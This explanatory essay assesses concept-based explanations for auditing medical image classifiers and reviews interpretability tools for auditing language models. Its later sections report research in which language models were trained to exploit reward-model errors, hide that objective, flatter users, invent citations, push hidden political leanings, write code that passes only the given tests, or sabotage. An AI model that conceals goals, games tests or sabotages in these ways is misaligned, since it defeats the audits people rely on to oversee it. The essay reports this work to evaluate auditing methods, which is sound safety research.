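The second CAV was trained on images without horses. Averaged over the 148 objects, CAVs trained this way were still right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary CAVs and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of CAV had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which are different objects from similar rooms.

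The researchers conclude that ordinary CAVs rely heavily on spurious correlations. I think the experiment slightly overstates this. The researchers used the first CAV to choose the training images for the second, so the two are bound to be somewhat similar. The first CAV's mistakes may also include cows as well as empty meadows. Confusing cows with horses would make the CAV imprecise, but it would still be responding to features the animals share, such as legs and a body, rather than to the background.

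In their other test, whose result is harder to dismiss, they cut the objects out of the test images and put them on random backgrounds. The accuracy of ordinary CAVs fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Some of the drop may come from how odd such pictures look, but the objects themselves hadn't changed. CAVs fitted to the object's outline fell less, from 63% to 59%, though they were much less accurate to begin with.

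Ordinary CAVs still have some value. Moving the activations towards "dog" raised the scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes.

An auditor can also swap backgrounds if she has outlines of the concept, but this won't reveal a confusion within the object itself, such as between bone spurs and a narrowed joint. She can also look at the images that activate the CAV most, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this less effective for spotting spurious correlations than maps of which parts of an image activate the CAV. For "building", those maps often highlighted an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because the CAV was sensitive to sky.

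### The same concept from different pictures

Another check is to define the concept again with different images. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) did this for a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, using two public collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. The network stayed the same, but its explanations changed a lot. The leading concepts for an ice hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For a corn field, "dog" was among the leading concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k. An auditor who had only the Pascal explanation might reasonably suspect that the network was using dogs as a shortcut for recognising corn fields.

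These explanations came from a simple method that predicts the network's answers from the labelled concepts. CAVs were no more stable. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted them for 32 concepts in both collections. The CAVs detected their concepts well within each collection, but the average cosine similarity between a concept's two CAVs was only about 0.08. In the layer's 512 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.04, so the two CAVs for "bag" or "box" had very little in common. The researchers didn't report whether the TCAV scores changed as much.

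One recommendation is to use example images similar to the network's training data. This makes the explanation more relevant to the network, but the images can then contain the same correlation that the auditor is trying to detect. A second collection of images helps most when it lacks such correlations. If both collections contain the same one, agreement between their explanations proves little.

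The choice of images without the concept also affects the explanation. Nicolson and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier with clinical concepts, using images labelled "absent" as the counterexamples. The CAV for regular blood vessel structures was most similar to the one for irregular structures, probably because both had the same counterexamples. The researchers concluded they couldn't interpret the scores.

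An auditor can also clear a bad model because of where a concept appears in the example images. In the same study, the CAV for "dark borders" responded mainly to the top of the image. After the researchers randomly flipped the example images, the CAVs for possible shortcuts became more accurate, and their TCAV scores were significant in more layers. If all of the engineer's examples have the tag in the upper left corner, a low score may be weak evidence of how the model treats tags elsewhere.

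The choice of layer can reverse the result. Rulers appear in some photographs of skin lesions, so a model may use them as a shortcut. Tests of the concept "ruler" suggested a positive influence on the melanoma score at one layer and a negative influence at another, although the CAVs were almost equally accurate. In a standard image classifier, at least a quarter of the layers gave a different result from the rest for 14% of the combinations of concept and class. Testing several layers reveals such conflicts but doesn't show which result is right, and every layer may give the same wrong result if the examples are confounded.

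### Explaining a bathroom by its toilet

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the network can recognise a toilet. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training simple classifiers to detect the concepts from a network's features. They scored these by normalised average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above those without it and allows comparisons between rare and common concepts. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were supposed to explain. For bird species, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of its five leading concepts, which ranged from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

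The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because a whole network had learned to recognise them, while only a linear classifier on fixed features was used to detect the concepts. But if the network can barely detect screen doors, it is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by them. An auditor can discard concepts that are harder to detect than the class. The remaining concepts may still be mere correlates, and Ramaswamy and colleagues call this test necessary but not sufficient.

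People also have trouble detecting the concepts. In a study with 125 online workers, the researchers showed pictures of scenes and asked which concepts from a list were present. The interface used the answers to calculate a score for each of four classes, and participants then guessed which class the model had chosen. One group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts. The table gives the median for time and averages for everything else.

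| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, the prediction is the class that scores highest on the concepts people ticked. The researchers chose only images for which correct ticks would always give the model's answer, but people made enough mistakes that their ticks gave that answer less than two thirds of the time. The advantage over example images is small and could be due to chance, since the group that saw 32 concepts had 50 people, the other groups had 25 each, and individuals differed widely.

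Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts, mainly because 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, while 6% preferred 64. Performance didn't drop sharply at 32: recognition had already dropped at 16, predictions barely changed, and nobody did the recognition task with 64. A shorter list is easier to check but more likely to omit the tag.

### Tail colour without a tail

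A concept bottleneck model can mislead the engineer even though its answer depends on the listed concepts. If most tagged knees have bone spurs, the model may predict "bone spurs" from the tag, and the engineer will see a medically sensible explanation for a decision based on the tag.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested whether concept predictions depend on the right part of the image. In one test, they covered the part a concept describes, such as a bird's tail, and recorded how much the predicted concept changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they covered an unrelated part instead. If a model uses the tail to predict tail colour, its prediction should change a lot when the tail is covered and hardly at all when an unrelated part is covered.

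Covering the relevant part of a bird produced an average change of 0.113, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. In one example, the model kept predicting the tail's colour after a black patch covered the tail, probably by inferring it from the body or head. The training labels may encourage this. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that this dataset assigns concepts to whole species, so a bird photographed from behind can still be labelled "striped breast".

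Raman and colleagues also ran a harsher test on pictures of squares and triangles. They kept the region around one shape fixed and searched for the change elsewhere in the picture that would most alter the predicted concept for that shape. The shapes were independent, so the models had no shortcut to learn, and every model classified the shapes perfectly. Even so, the predictions changed by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest models.

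Those altered pictures can look unlike anything in the real data, so they are weaker evidence about everyday use than the covered tail. The deepest model did well when the researchers only covered shapes, with a change of 0.500 for the relevant shape and 0.052 for an unrelated one. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe deliberate attacks that alter the image so that the predicted concepts change while the model's answer stays the same.

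Raman and colleagues suggest training on more varied combinations of concepts and using newer kinds of bottleneck, though the evidence for the latter is mixed. One newer kind, the concept embedding model, reduced the worst-case change for shapes from 1.0 to 0.72, but it reacted almost as much when the researchers covered an unrelated shape (0.355) as when they covered the right one (0.380).

The engineer could cover the tag and see whether the value of "bone spurs" changes. Overwriting that value inside the model would show only how the grade depends on the concept, not where the value came from. Covering parts of the image doesn't work for properties that have no location, such as a scanner's exposure setting.

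Users might notice some of these errors themselves. In two experiments with 705 people in total, Bogani and colleagues had participants classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or birds as one of two sparrow species. Some participants were allowed to correct the values of the six concepts that a bottleneck model displayed. For emails, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. For birds, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. About a third of the participants who could make corrections never made any. If errors were spread evenly across participants, the other two-thirds changed roughly a third of the wrong values for emails and half for birds.

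Showing concepts offered some protection against the model's wrong answers. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts but couldn't edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer (p = 0.047). There was no such significant difference for birds.

These participants could catch a concept whose value was visibly wrong. But a model that predicts "bone spurs" from the tag will often give the right value, because tagged knees usually have bone spurs. In those cases, a radiologist who compares the list of concepts with the X-ray will find nothing to correct.

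## What have concept audits of medical imaging models found?

Researchers have applied concept-based explanations to medical images of eyes, skin, breast cancer and chests. Such an audit can support three claims, which are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the method can display a flaw. For example, if a model relies on a ruler in the picture, the explanation includes the ruler. A stronger claim is that the method can reveal a flaw nobody suspected. The third, which matters most to a hospital, is that clinicians who see the explanation catch more flaws than clinicians who don't.

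### Models that seemed to agree with doctors

When Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, they tested it on a model that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). They tested signs that doctors use for the same grading, such as tiny aneurysms and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the relevant signs had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score.

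The results for grade 1, mild disease, didn't match medical practice. A type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a fairly high score for this grade, and the model often graded mild cases as moderate. The one doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. The researchers didn't report retraining the model or comparing TCAV with another way of investigating the error.

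The high TCAV score for grade 1 doesn't by itself explain why the model overrates mild cases. It means that more aneurysms raise the model's score for "mild", which on its own should make the model choose "mild" more often. Aneurysms could still lead to overrating if they raise the score for "moderate" even more. For example, if each aneurysm adds 1 to the mild score and 3 to the moderate score, a patient with mild disease and a few aneurysms may be graded as moderate. The doctor's suggestion would then make the error worse, because without the 1 point for "mild", each aneurysm would favour "moderate" by 3 points instead of 2. TCAV results for the moderate grade would have helped to settle this, but the paper presents them only for grades 1 and 4.

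Comparing the model's grades with the doctors' is enough to show that it overrates mild cases, so TCAV contributed at most a possible reason for the error. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) applied TCAV to this task again, using 20 sets of counterexamples per concept and a significance test. That helps to rule out chance results, but a significant score for one grade doesn't show how the same sign affects the next grade.

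Some medical signs are a matter of degree. A cell nucleus, for instance, can be slightly or greatly enlarged. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replaced TCAV's classifier with a regression. They measured a property c in each image and fitted a vector v so that

c ≈ v · f(x)

where f(x) is again a layer's activations. The vector points in the direction in which the property increases, and the directional derivatives then work as in TCAV.

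Graziani and colleagues used a network that classified small patches of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients as tumour or non-tumour with 92.4% accuracy. They chose six measurements of the size, shape and texture of the nuclei, based on a grading system that pathologists use. A texture measure called contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75, so more contrast usually raised the tumour score. Another, called correlation, had a TCAV score of 0.1, so more correlation usually lowered the tumour score. They consider this consistent with the grading system, in which unusually dark nuclei are a warning sign.

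This is only a loose match, because a nucleus can be dark without much internal contrast. Texture can also depend on how a laboratory stains and scans its slides. The researchers standardised the staining to reduce differences between hospitals, but a model that relied on any remaining differences might produce the same contrast score. They suggest that unusual values could reveal such differences, but they didn't test this.

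They also proposed an alternative to the TCAV score, partly because TCAV ignores the size of each effect:

Br = R² × (μ / σ)

R² measures how well the regression fits, μ is the mean of the directional derivatives, and σ is their standard deviation. The new score, Br, correctly ruled out an unstable shape measure that had passed TCAV's significance test. But Br doesn't really measure the size of an effect, because if every derivative were twenty times smaller, μ and σ would shrink by the same factor and Br would stay the same.

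Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, reported even closer agreement with doctors. They audited a network from a Brazilian laboratory's successful entry in a 2017 competition, which distinguishes ordinary moles, melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The concepts came from two public collections with labels for the signs dermatologists look for. Regular patterns of pigment raised the score for moles, while irregular streaks and a bluish-white veil raised it for melanoma. The researchers concluded that the network uses these concepts correctly.

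A network that ignored streaks might have produced the same results. The example images were all moles or melanomas, and irregular streaks are a sign of melanoma, so a CAV for "irregular streaks" may point partly towards "melanoma". The same problem arose with the coloured bars of Goyal and colleagues.

Most of the signs of melanoma also raised the score for seborrhoeic keratosis, which fits this suspicion because we would expect it if the CAVs partly represented "not an ordinary mole". Lucieri and colleagues instead cite a study that found similar structures in seborrhoeic keratosis. They may be right, but they hadn't said beforehand which results would count as a flaw. They took the unexpected scores as further evidence that the model was sound, whereas the retina auditors treated an unexpected score as a clue to an error.

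The audit also had no concepts for artefacts such as rulers, and the bone-age experiment by Adebayo and colleagues suggests that clinical concepts alone wouldn't reveal a model's reliance on them. In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) later trained a different network on images from the same 2017 competition and found that dark corners, dark borders and hairs influenced it.

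### Stickers, plasters and pacemakers

Labelling concepts in medical images takes a lot of expert time. To reduce this work, Chanwoo Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model*, trained a model called MONET on 105,550 skin images paired with text from the medical literature. MONET scores how well an image matches a phrase, so an auditor can search a large collection for a concept without labelling any images. Dermatologists checked its annotations and found them accurate.

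The team used MONET to audit the ISIC collection, a set of over 70,000 skin images widely used to train medical models. According to the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), lesions with orange stickers were mostly benign. One possible reason is that doctors often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tend to be benign.

That finding concerns the images, although the team also demonstrated MONET on models. It shows that a model could learn to treat stickers as a sign of a harmless lesion, but not that any model has done so. The finding was probably not a complete surprise. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes plasters beside benign lesions as a well-known example of a shortcut.

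Pahde and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, some of whom developed concept relevance propagation, searched for artefacts in models trained on skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and recordings of the heart's electrical activity. For each image, they calculated how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the model's answer, then grouped images with similar contributions. A group that stands apart may reflect a separate rule, so a person checks what its images have in common.

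Grouping images by concept produced groups of melanoma images with rulers, moles with plasters, and chest X-rays with pacemakers from patients with enlarged hearts. Grouping them by heatmap instead scattered the ruler images. Heatmaps worked better for a black circle, which always appeared in a similar place. This comparison favours concepts, but it tests how well images form groups, not whether people find the flaw.

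All these artefacts were known. Earlier researchers had even labelled the rulers, plasters and pacemakers that Pahde and colleagues used to check their method.

A possible discovery was that some neurons with an unusual role in the melanoma predictions responded to a bluish tint. Pahde and colleagues list the tint as an artefact, along with rulers. But Lucieri and colleagues included a bluish-white veil among the signs of melanoma they tested, and they cite a study that rated it the most useful single indicator. The network may be using the same sign a dermatologist would if the tint is in the lesion, or a shortcut if the tint comes from the camera. Someone with clinical training would have to decide which it is, and the paper doesn't report such a judgement.

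The method can also miss a serious flaw. In one test, the researchers added a timestamp to 10% of the endoscopy images that showed disease. A vision transformer network learned to rely on the timestamp. Its accuracy was 93% on normal test images but 42% when every image had the stamp. Yet in the researchers' display of the network's main patterns of reasoning, the patterns differed mostly in clinically relevant features, and none focused mainly on the timestamp. An auditor who used only this display could easily have approved the network.

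### From dark corners to a retrained model

The audit by Yan and colleagues runs from finding an artefact to retraining the model. They used a standard network trained on skin images from ISIC. They computed a heatmap for each image in a sample, combined it with the image, and grouped the results. People then labelled the groups, which included dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hairs and air pockets. The search therefore used heatmaps, and concepts came in afterwards. Dark corners, rulers and air pockets had also appeared in earlier papers as possible shortcuts.

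To test a correction, the researchers built five smaller datasets from 3,576 real images, each with one artefact tied to one class. In one, every melanoma in the training data had dark corners. This link did not hold in the test images, so a model that relied on dark corners would do badly.

They then fitted CAVs for 12 clinical concepts and the five artefacts, using 70 images with each concept and 70 without it. They replaced the network's last step with one that works only from these concept scores. For the melanoma dataset, they wrote one rule, which told the model to ignore dark corners, and retrained the model with a penalty for breaking it. Leaving out a term that keeps the model simple, the training objective was

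loss = classification error + λ × (∂ŷ/∂c)²

where ŷ is the model's prediction, c is its score for "dark corners", and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures how much the prediction changes with the dark corners. With λ = 1,000, a derivative of 0.3 adds 90 to the loss, while a derivative of 0.01 adds only 0.1, so training pushes the model to stop using that concept.

Accuracy on melanomas rose from 23.5% to 85.0%. The table shows overall accuracy, in percent, for all five datasets.

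| Artefact and its class | Original network | Concepts, no rule | Concepts and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9 | 59.4 | 83.2 |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| Hairs, benign | 64.3 | 64.3 | 74.9 |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |

The gains were large for dark corners and hairs but small for the other artefacts. Results for rulers varied by more than six points between runs, so that improvement could be due to chance.

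The correction for dark corners also lowered accuracy on benign lesions, from about 98% to about 81%. These numbers are estimated from the overall figures, given that half the images in each dataset were benign. They are approximate because the figures for melanomas may come from a different set of runs. Out of 100 melanomas and 100 benign lesions, the retrained model would catch about 61 more melanomas than the original and raise about 17 more false alarms. That may be a good trade for a screening tool, but a clinic would want to know about the extra false alarms.

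How the researchers applied the rule mattered a great deal. When they instead edited the weights of a post-hoc concept bottleneck, much as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did in their pruning study, accuracy was only 57.2%. Here too, removing a concept without retraining didn't help.

Yan and colleagues also tried to correct a flaw that they hadn't planted. Earlier research had shown that skin disease models often do worse on dark skin, which is rare in their training images. The researchers made a model ignore the concept "dark skin" and measured how often it ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one. For patients with dark skin, this rose from 57.9% to 60.0%, an increase not much larger than the variation between runs.

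The study shows that someone who knows about an artefact can use a concept to reduce a model's reliance on it. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so we can't tell from the study whether a dermatologist would have noticed the dark corners in the model's explanation.

### A repaired score and a broken model

Recomputing the concept score after retraining may not show whether the flaw is gone. Pahde and colleagues provide a good test of this, because they measured both the concept's influence and the model's behaviour. They planted a black circle in skin images, a timestamp in endoscopy images and extra brightness in chest X-rays, then retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the artefact's CAV.

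The table shows the results before and after retraining. The last column gives accuracy on test images from all classes with the artefact added.

| Network and images | Influence of the artefact's CAV | Accuracy with the artefact |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, skin | 0.17 → 0.00 | 28% → 76% |
| ResNet50, endoscopy | 0.30 → 0.07 | 62% → 96% |
| ResNet50, chest | 0.33 → 0.00 | 44% → 79% |
| Vision transformer, skin | 1.47 → 0.00 | 27% → 31% |
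| Vision transformer, endoscopy | 0.45 → 0.00 | 42% → 42% |
| Vision transformer, chest | 0.38 → 0.00 | 25% → 31% |

Influence is the distance between the TCAV score and 0.5 for ResNet50, a common older type of network, but the directional derivative for the transformers, so the ResNet50 and transformer values in that column aren't comparable. Accuracy on images without the artefact barely changed in any row.

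The ResNet50 models improved a lot. The transformers kept failing even though the artefact's measured influence had dropped to zero, so an auditor who checked only that measure would have approved three faulty models. This is likely because the penalty targets the same derivative that the auditor measures, so a network can satisfy it by becoming insensitive to that one direction while still using the artefact through others.

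The TCAV score can also fail to reflect a successful repair. In the heart recordings, the researchers added a burst of static to half the cases of one condition. Retraining reduced false alarms for that condition from 43% to 9% on recordings with the static, but the TCAV score moved slightly further from 0.5.

An older method that penalises the use of marked pixels did better for the transformers, raising accuracy from 27% to 59% on skin images and from 42% to 54% on endoscopy images. It can't be used for the brightness artefact, which has no location to mark.

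Engineers who retrain a knee model should also test it on X-rays with pasted tags, because this kind of test revealed flaws in all three transformers.

### How many audits support each claim?

The table sorts the six audits by the three claims and lists what the researchers compared their method with.

| Audit | Displayed a flaw in a model? | Was the flaw unsuspected? | Role of clinicians | Comparison |
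|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, retina | Possibly | Unclear, but the error was visible in the grades | One doctor commented | None |
| Graziani and colleagues, breast cancer | No flaw reported | – | None reported | TCAV score |
| Lucieri and colleagues, skin | No flaw reported | – | None as users | Random CAVs |
| Kim, Gadgil and colleagues, skin | The sticker result concerns data | Probably not entirely | Dermatologists checked annotations | Other annotation models |
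| Pahde and colleagues, several types | Yes | Not for any confirmed flaw | None reported | Heatmaps, single neurons |
| Yan and colleagues, skin | Yes | Mostly known or planted | None reported | Unedited models, other ways of editing |

Two of the six audits clearly showed a flaw in a model, and the retina audit may be a third. None established that concepts had revealed a flaw nobody suspected, and none measured whether clinicians became better at catching flaws.

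Despite the lack of evidence from clinicians, others have recommended concepts to them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue images, describes concept-based explanations as directly auditable by clinicians, with the drawback that the concepts must be labelled. A pathologist can certainly read a term such as "necrosis" (dead tissue) more easily than a list of neuron activations, but these audits didn't test whether that pathologist would notice that the model was using the stain instead.

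*Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) lists concept audits in medicine beyond these six, including one of a model that predicts biomarkers for breast cancer. The count also depends on what researchers publish. If 20 teams test a method on a known artefact and only the 10 for whom it works publish, the method will appear to work every time. The two clear successes show that concepts can reveal a flaw, but they are weak evidence of how often an auditor should expect that.

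Selective emphasis within a paper has a similar effect. Pahde and colleagues state in their abstract that they reduced biases in vision transformers, but they report the failures of the concept-based corrections in the appendix. They deserve credit for publishing those numbers.

Published reports could understate or overstate how often concept audits discover shortcuts. A company that finds an embarrassing shortcut in its own product may fix it quietly, so some discoveries may never become public. But a research team promoting a new method would have a strong reason to publish such a discovery, because it would show the method's value. The lack of a clear example is therefore some evidence that these discoveries are rare.

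There is a lack of studies in which concepts helped clinicians catch flaws in a model. Probably few teams have tested for this benefit, and any that did may not have found it. A preference for positive results can't explain the lack, because researchers would be especially keen to publish a study that found the benefit.

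## Do learned features help people audit language models?

Researchers have planted flaws in language models, given the models to auditors who didn't know what the flaws were, and recorded whether the auditors found them. The medical audits included no such test. The planted flaws are harder to find by chance than a hospital tag. For example, a model might favour one country's interests only in conversations about foreign policy, so an auditor who never raises the subject won't see the bias.

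The concepts in these audits come mostly from sparse autoencoders. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and each layer passes on a list of numbers for every token. If x is one such list, the autoencoder computes

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

where z records how active each learned feature is, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features. The function f typically sets negative values to zero. Training favours an accurate x̂ but also keeps most entries of z at zero. Each feature has its own direction in W₂. If "plant" is active at 3 and "garden" at 1, then x̂ is three times the first direction plus the second, plus a constant.

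Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, has 26 layers, each of which outputs 2,304 numbers per token. A public set of autoencoders turns each layer's output into 16,384 features, or about 426,000 across all layers, which is too many for anyone to read through.

### Searching the dictionary

An auditor therefore needs a way to search the features. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. A language model wrote a short description of each feature after reading passages that strongly activate it. The auditor types a phrase, and the tool ranks features by how close their descriptions are to the phrase in meaning. She can then read the passages for a feature, enter her own text to see which words activate it, and turn it up or down to see how the model's output changes.

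In one demonstration, a user searched for "plant" and found a feature described as references to plants. The description was not quite right, because one passage that strongly activated the feature used "plant" to mean a factory. When the user turned the feature up, the model mentioned more plants in its continuation of a sentence about a garden.

As with TCAV, the auditor needs a suspicion to type in. Without one, she has only a map of thousands of features to browse.

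Li and colleagues tested the tool with 12 computer science students who had worked on language model research. The students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a topic of their choice. They then rated the tool's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5, and the average rating for every question was between 4.33 and 4.67. The study had no comparison group and did not include a flawed model for the students to detect.

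The descriptions are often poor. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 automatic descriptions of features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and judged that 19 failed. Seven didn't properly capture when the feature was active, and seven described the input even though the feature mainly concerned what the model would write next. Two were plainly wrong, and three were too unclear or wordy to use.

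They also asked experts in the field to describe 27 features by hand, using tools to test and steer them. A language model then used each description to predict which sentences would activate the feature. It was right 58% of the time with the experts' descriptions and 85% with the automatic ones.

Parkhamchuk and Payne doubt that the experts understood the features less well. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This description scored 59%, while the automatic one, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. A feature's strongest activations often fit a clear pattern, but they make up less than 2% of the total, and the rest are much noisier. An expert who also describes the noisier activations writes a more accurate description, but one that is harder to apply. This is a problem for auditors, who are most likely to see the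 short, clear label even though it may be less accurate.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The main test with human auditors is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the audited model, a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

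The flaw involves reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Researchers invented an academic paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, ranging from a harmless preference for recipes with chocolate to a harmful aversion to recommending that people see a doctor. They trained the language model on documents about this paper, then trained it to act on 47 of the preferences while concealing that it was doing so.

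To win, an auditor must discover that the model exploits what it has learned about errors in reward models. Putting chocolate in a recipe is one symptom of this, and noticing it is not enough.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams played an auditing game without knowing the model's objective, and three of them found it. This is much better than the unwarned participants did in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, but these were research teams, and they had been told that something was wrong.

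It is much less clear that the features were responsible for this success. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that in the company's earlier experiments with this game, some interpretability tools could lead an auditor to the answer, but they did so by helping to trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. Outside auditors often can't search that data, although a company auditing its own model usually can. Some flaws may also not come from any identifiable documents.

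Four teams are also too few to separate a tool's effect from the skill of the people using it. Suppose three teams with a tool win and the one without it loses. If the tool made no difference and exactly one team was going to lose anyway, there would still be a one in four chance that the losing team was the one without the tool.

A later test also included harmless models, so it is more informative about false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person and an AI auditor examined models that might be sabotaging Anthropic. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and the test covered Anthropic's whole auditing process, so we can't tell from it how much features helped.

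### AI auditors in the same game

Most of the recent evidence about features comes from AI auditors, because they can start the same auditing game afresh hundreds of times, with and without a tool. A person can play it only once, since afterwards they know the answer.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an AI auditor played the same game as the four teams. It could question the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, it suspected from the features that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. A single auditor found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many auditors working in parallel raised this to 42%.

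Interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in these experiments, the AI auditor could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the fictional paper. They suspect that the features were an indirect way to search for incriminating documents. If so, an auditor without those documents can't rely on the features to replace them.

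In a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, four for each of 14 behaviours. These included flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, two versions learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to reveal it. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it named ten possible behaviours and succeeded if any was right.

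With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sparse autoencoder features helped little on any type of model. The most useful tools relied only on the flawed model's outputs. A second language model wrote many varied prompts, and the auditor received all the responses. The best of these tools had the flawed model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and raised success to 58.0%. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training in concealment, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points.

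Features did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when asked about specific legislation. For one of these models, the auditor discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with features, which pointed it towards AI governance and criticism of government. With each of two of the tools that generate prompts, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

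In another case, the features showed the flaw, but the auditor missed it. A model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. One active feature had the description "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for the cheating.

The benchmark may slightly understate how much features help. The auditor saw only features active on 50 general prompts, so features for a behaviour with a narrow trigger might never have appeared. The autoencoder was also an existing public one, so it can't have learned from the planted behaviours. This second limitation is realistic, since nobody auditing an unfamiliar model knows which documents to train an autoencoder on.

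The success rates also don't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to flag a sound model. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and an audit with nine wrong guesses still counted as a full success if the tenth was right.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to human auditors. Anthropic warns that its AI auditors sometimes fail where a person wouldn't, for example by losing track of a long investigation. A person might have correctly identified the programming feature, but would have read far more slowly.

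### Losing to simpler methods

Features have also done badly outside auditing games. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks in 2025. That December, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems where it could measure progress. Nanda (2025) supported the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with an example from Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested. In that work, adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

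The usual alternative to learned features is a linear probe, a direction fitted to labelled examples, such as CAV. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's overview of the field, reports that attempts to use learned features for jobs such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. It adds that different teams found different features in the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

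The features' worse performance than a probe matters mostly for detecting known flaws, because training a probe to detect lies requires examples of lies. The auditing games are a better test of whether features can reveal unknown flaws, and features did poorly in those too.

An even simpler alternative is to read what the model wrote. Anthropic tested this with CHIVE, a system that edits a prompt and reruns the model to find which details caused an unexpected behaviour. None of the predictors that used interpretability tools anticipated the effects of such edits better than one given only the transcript.

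Some researchers now question whether a learned dictionary is necessary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that a model's individual neurons can often be described concisely, although researchers had largely dismissed them as too tangled to interpret.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the dictionary with sentences. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first turns a list of activations h into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

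‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt version. The researchers report how much of the variation in the activations survives the round trip. After a warm-up on text summaries the figure was typically 0.3 to 0.4, and after full training it was 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the description misses 30% of the variation.

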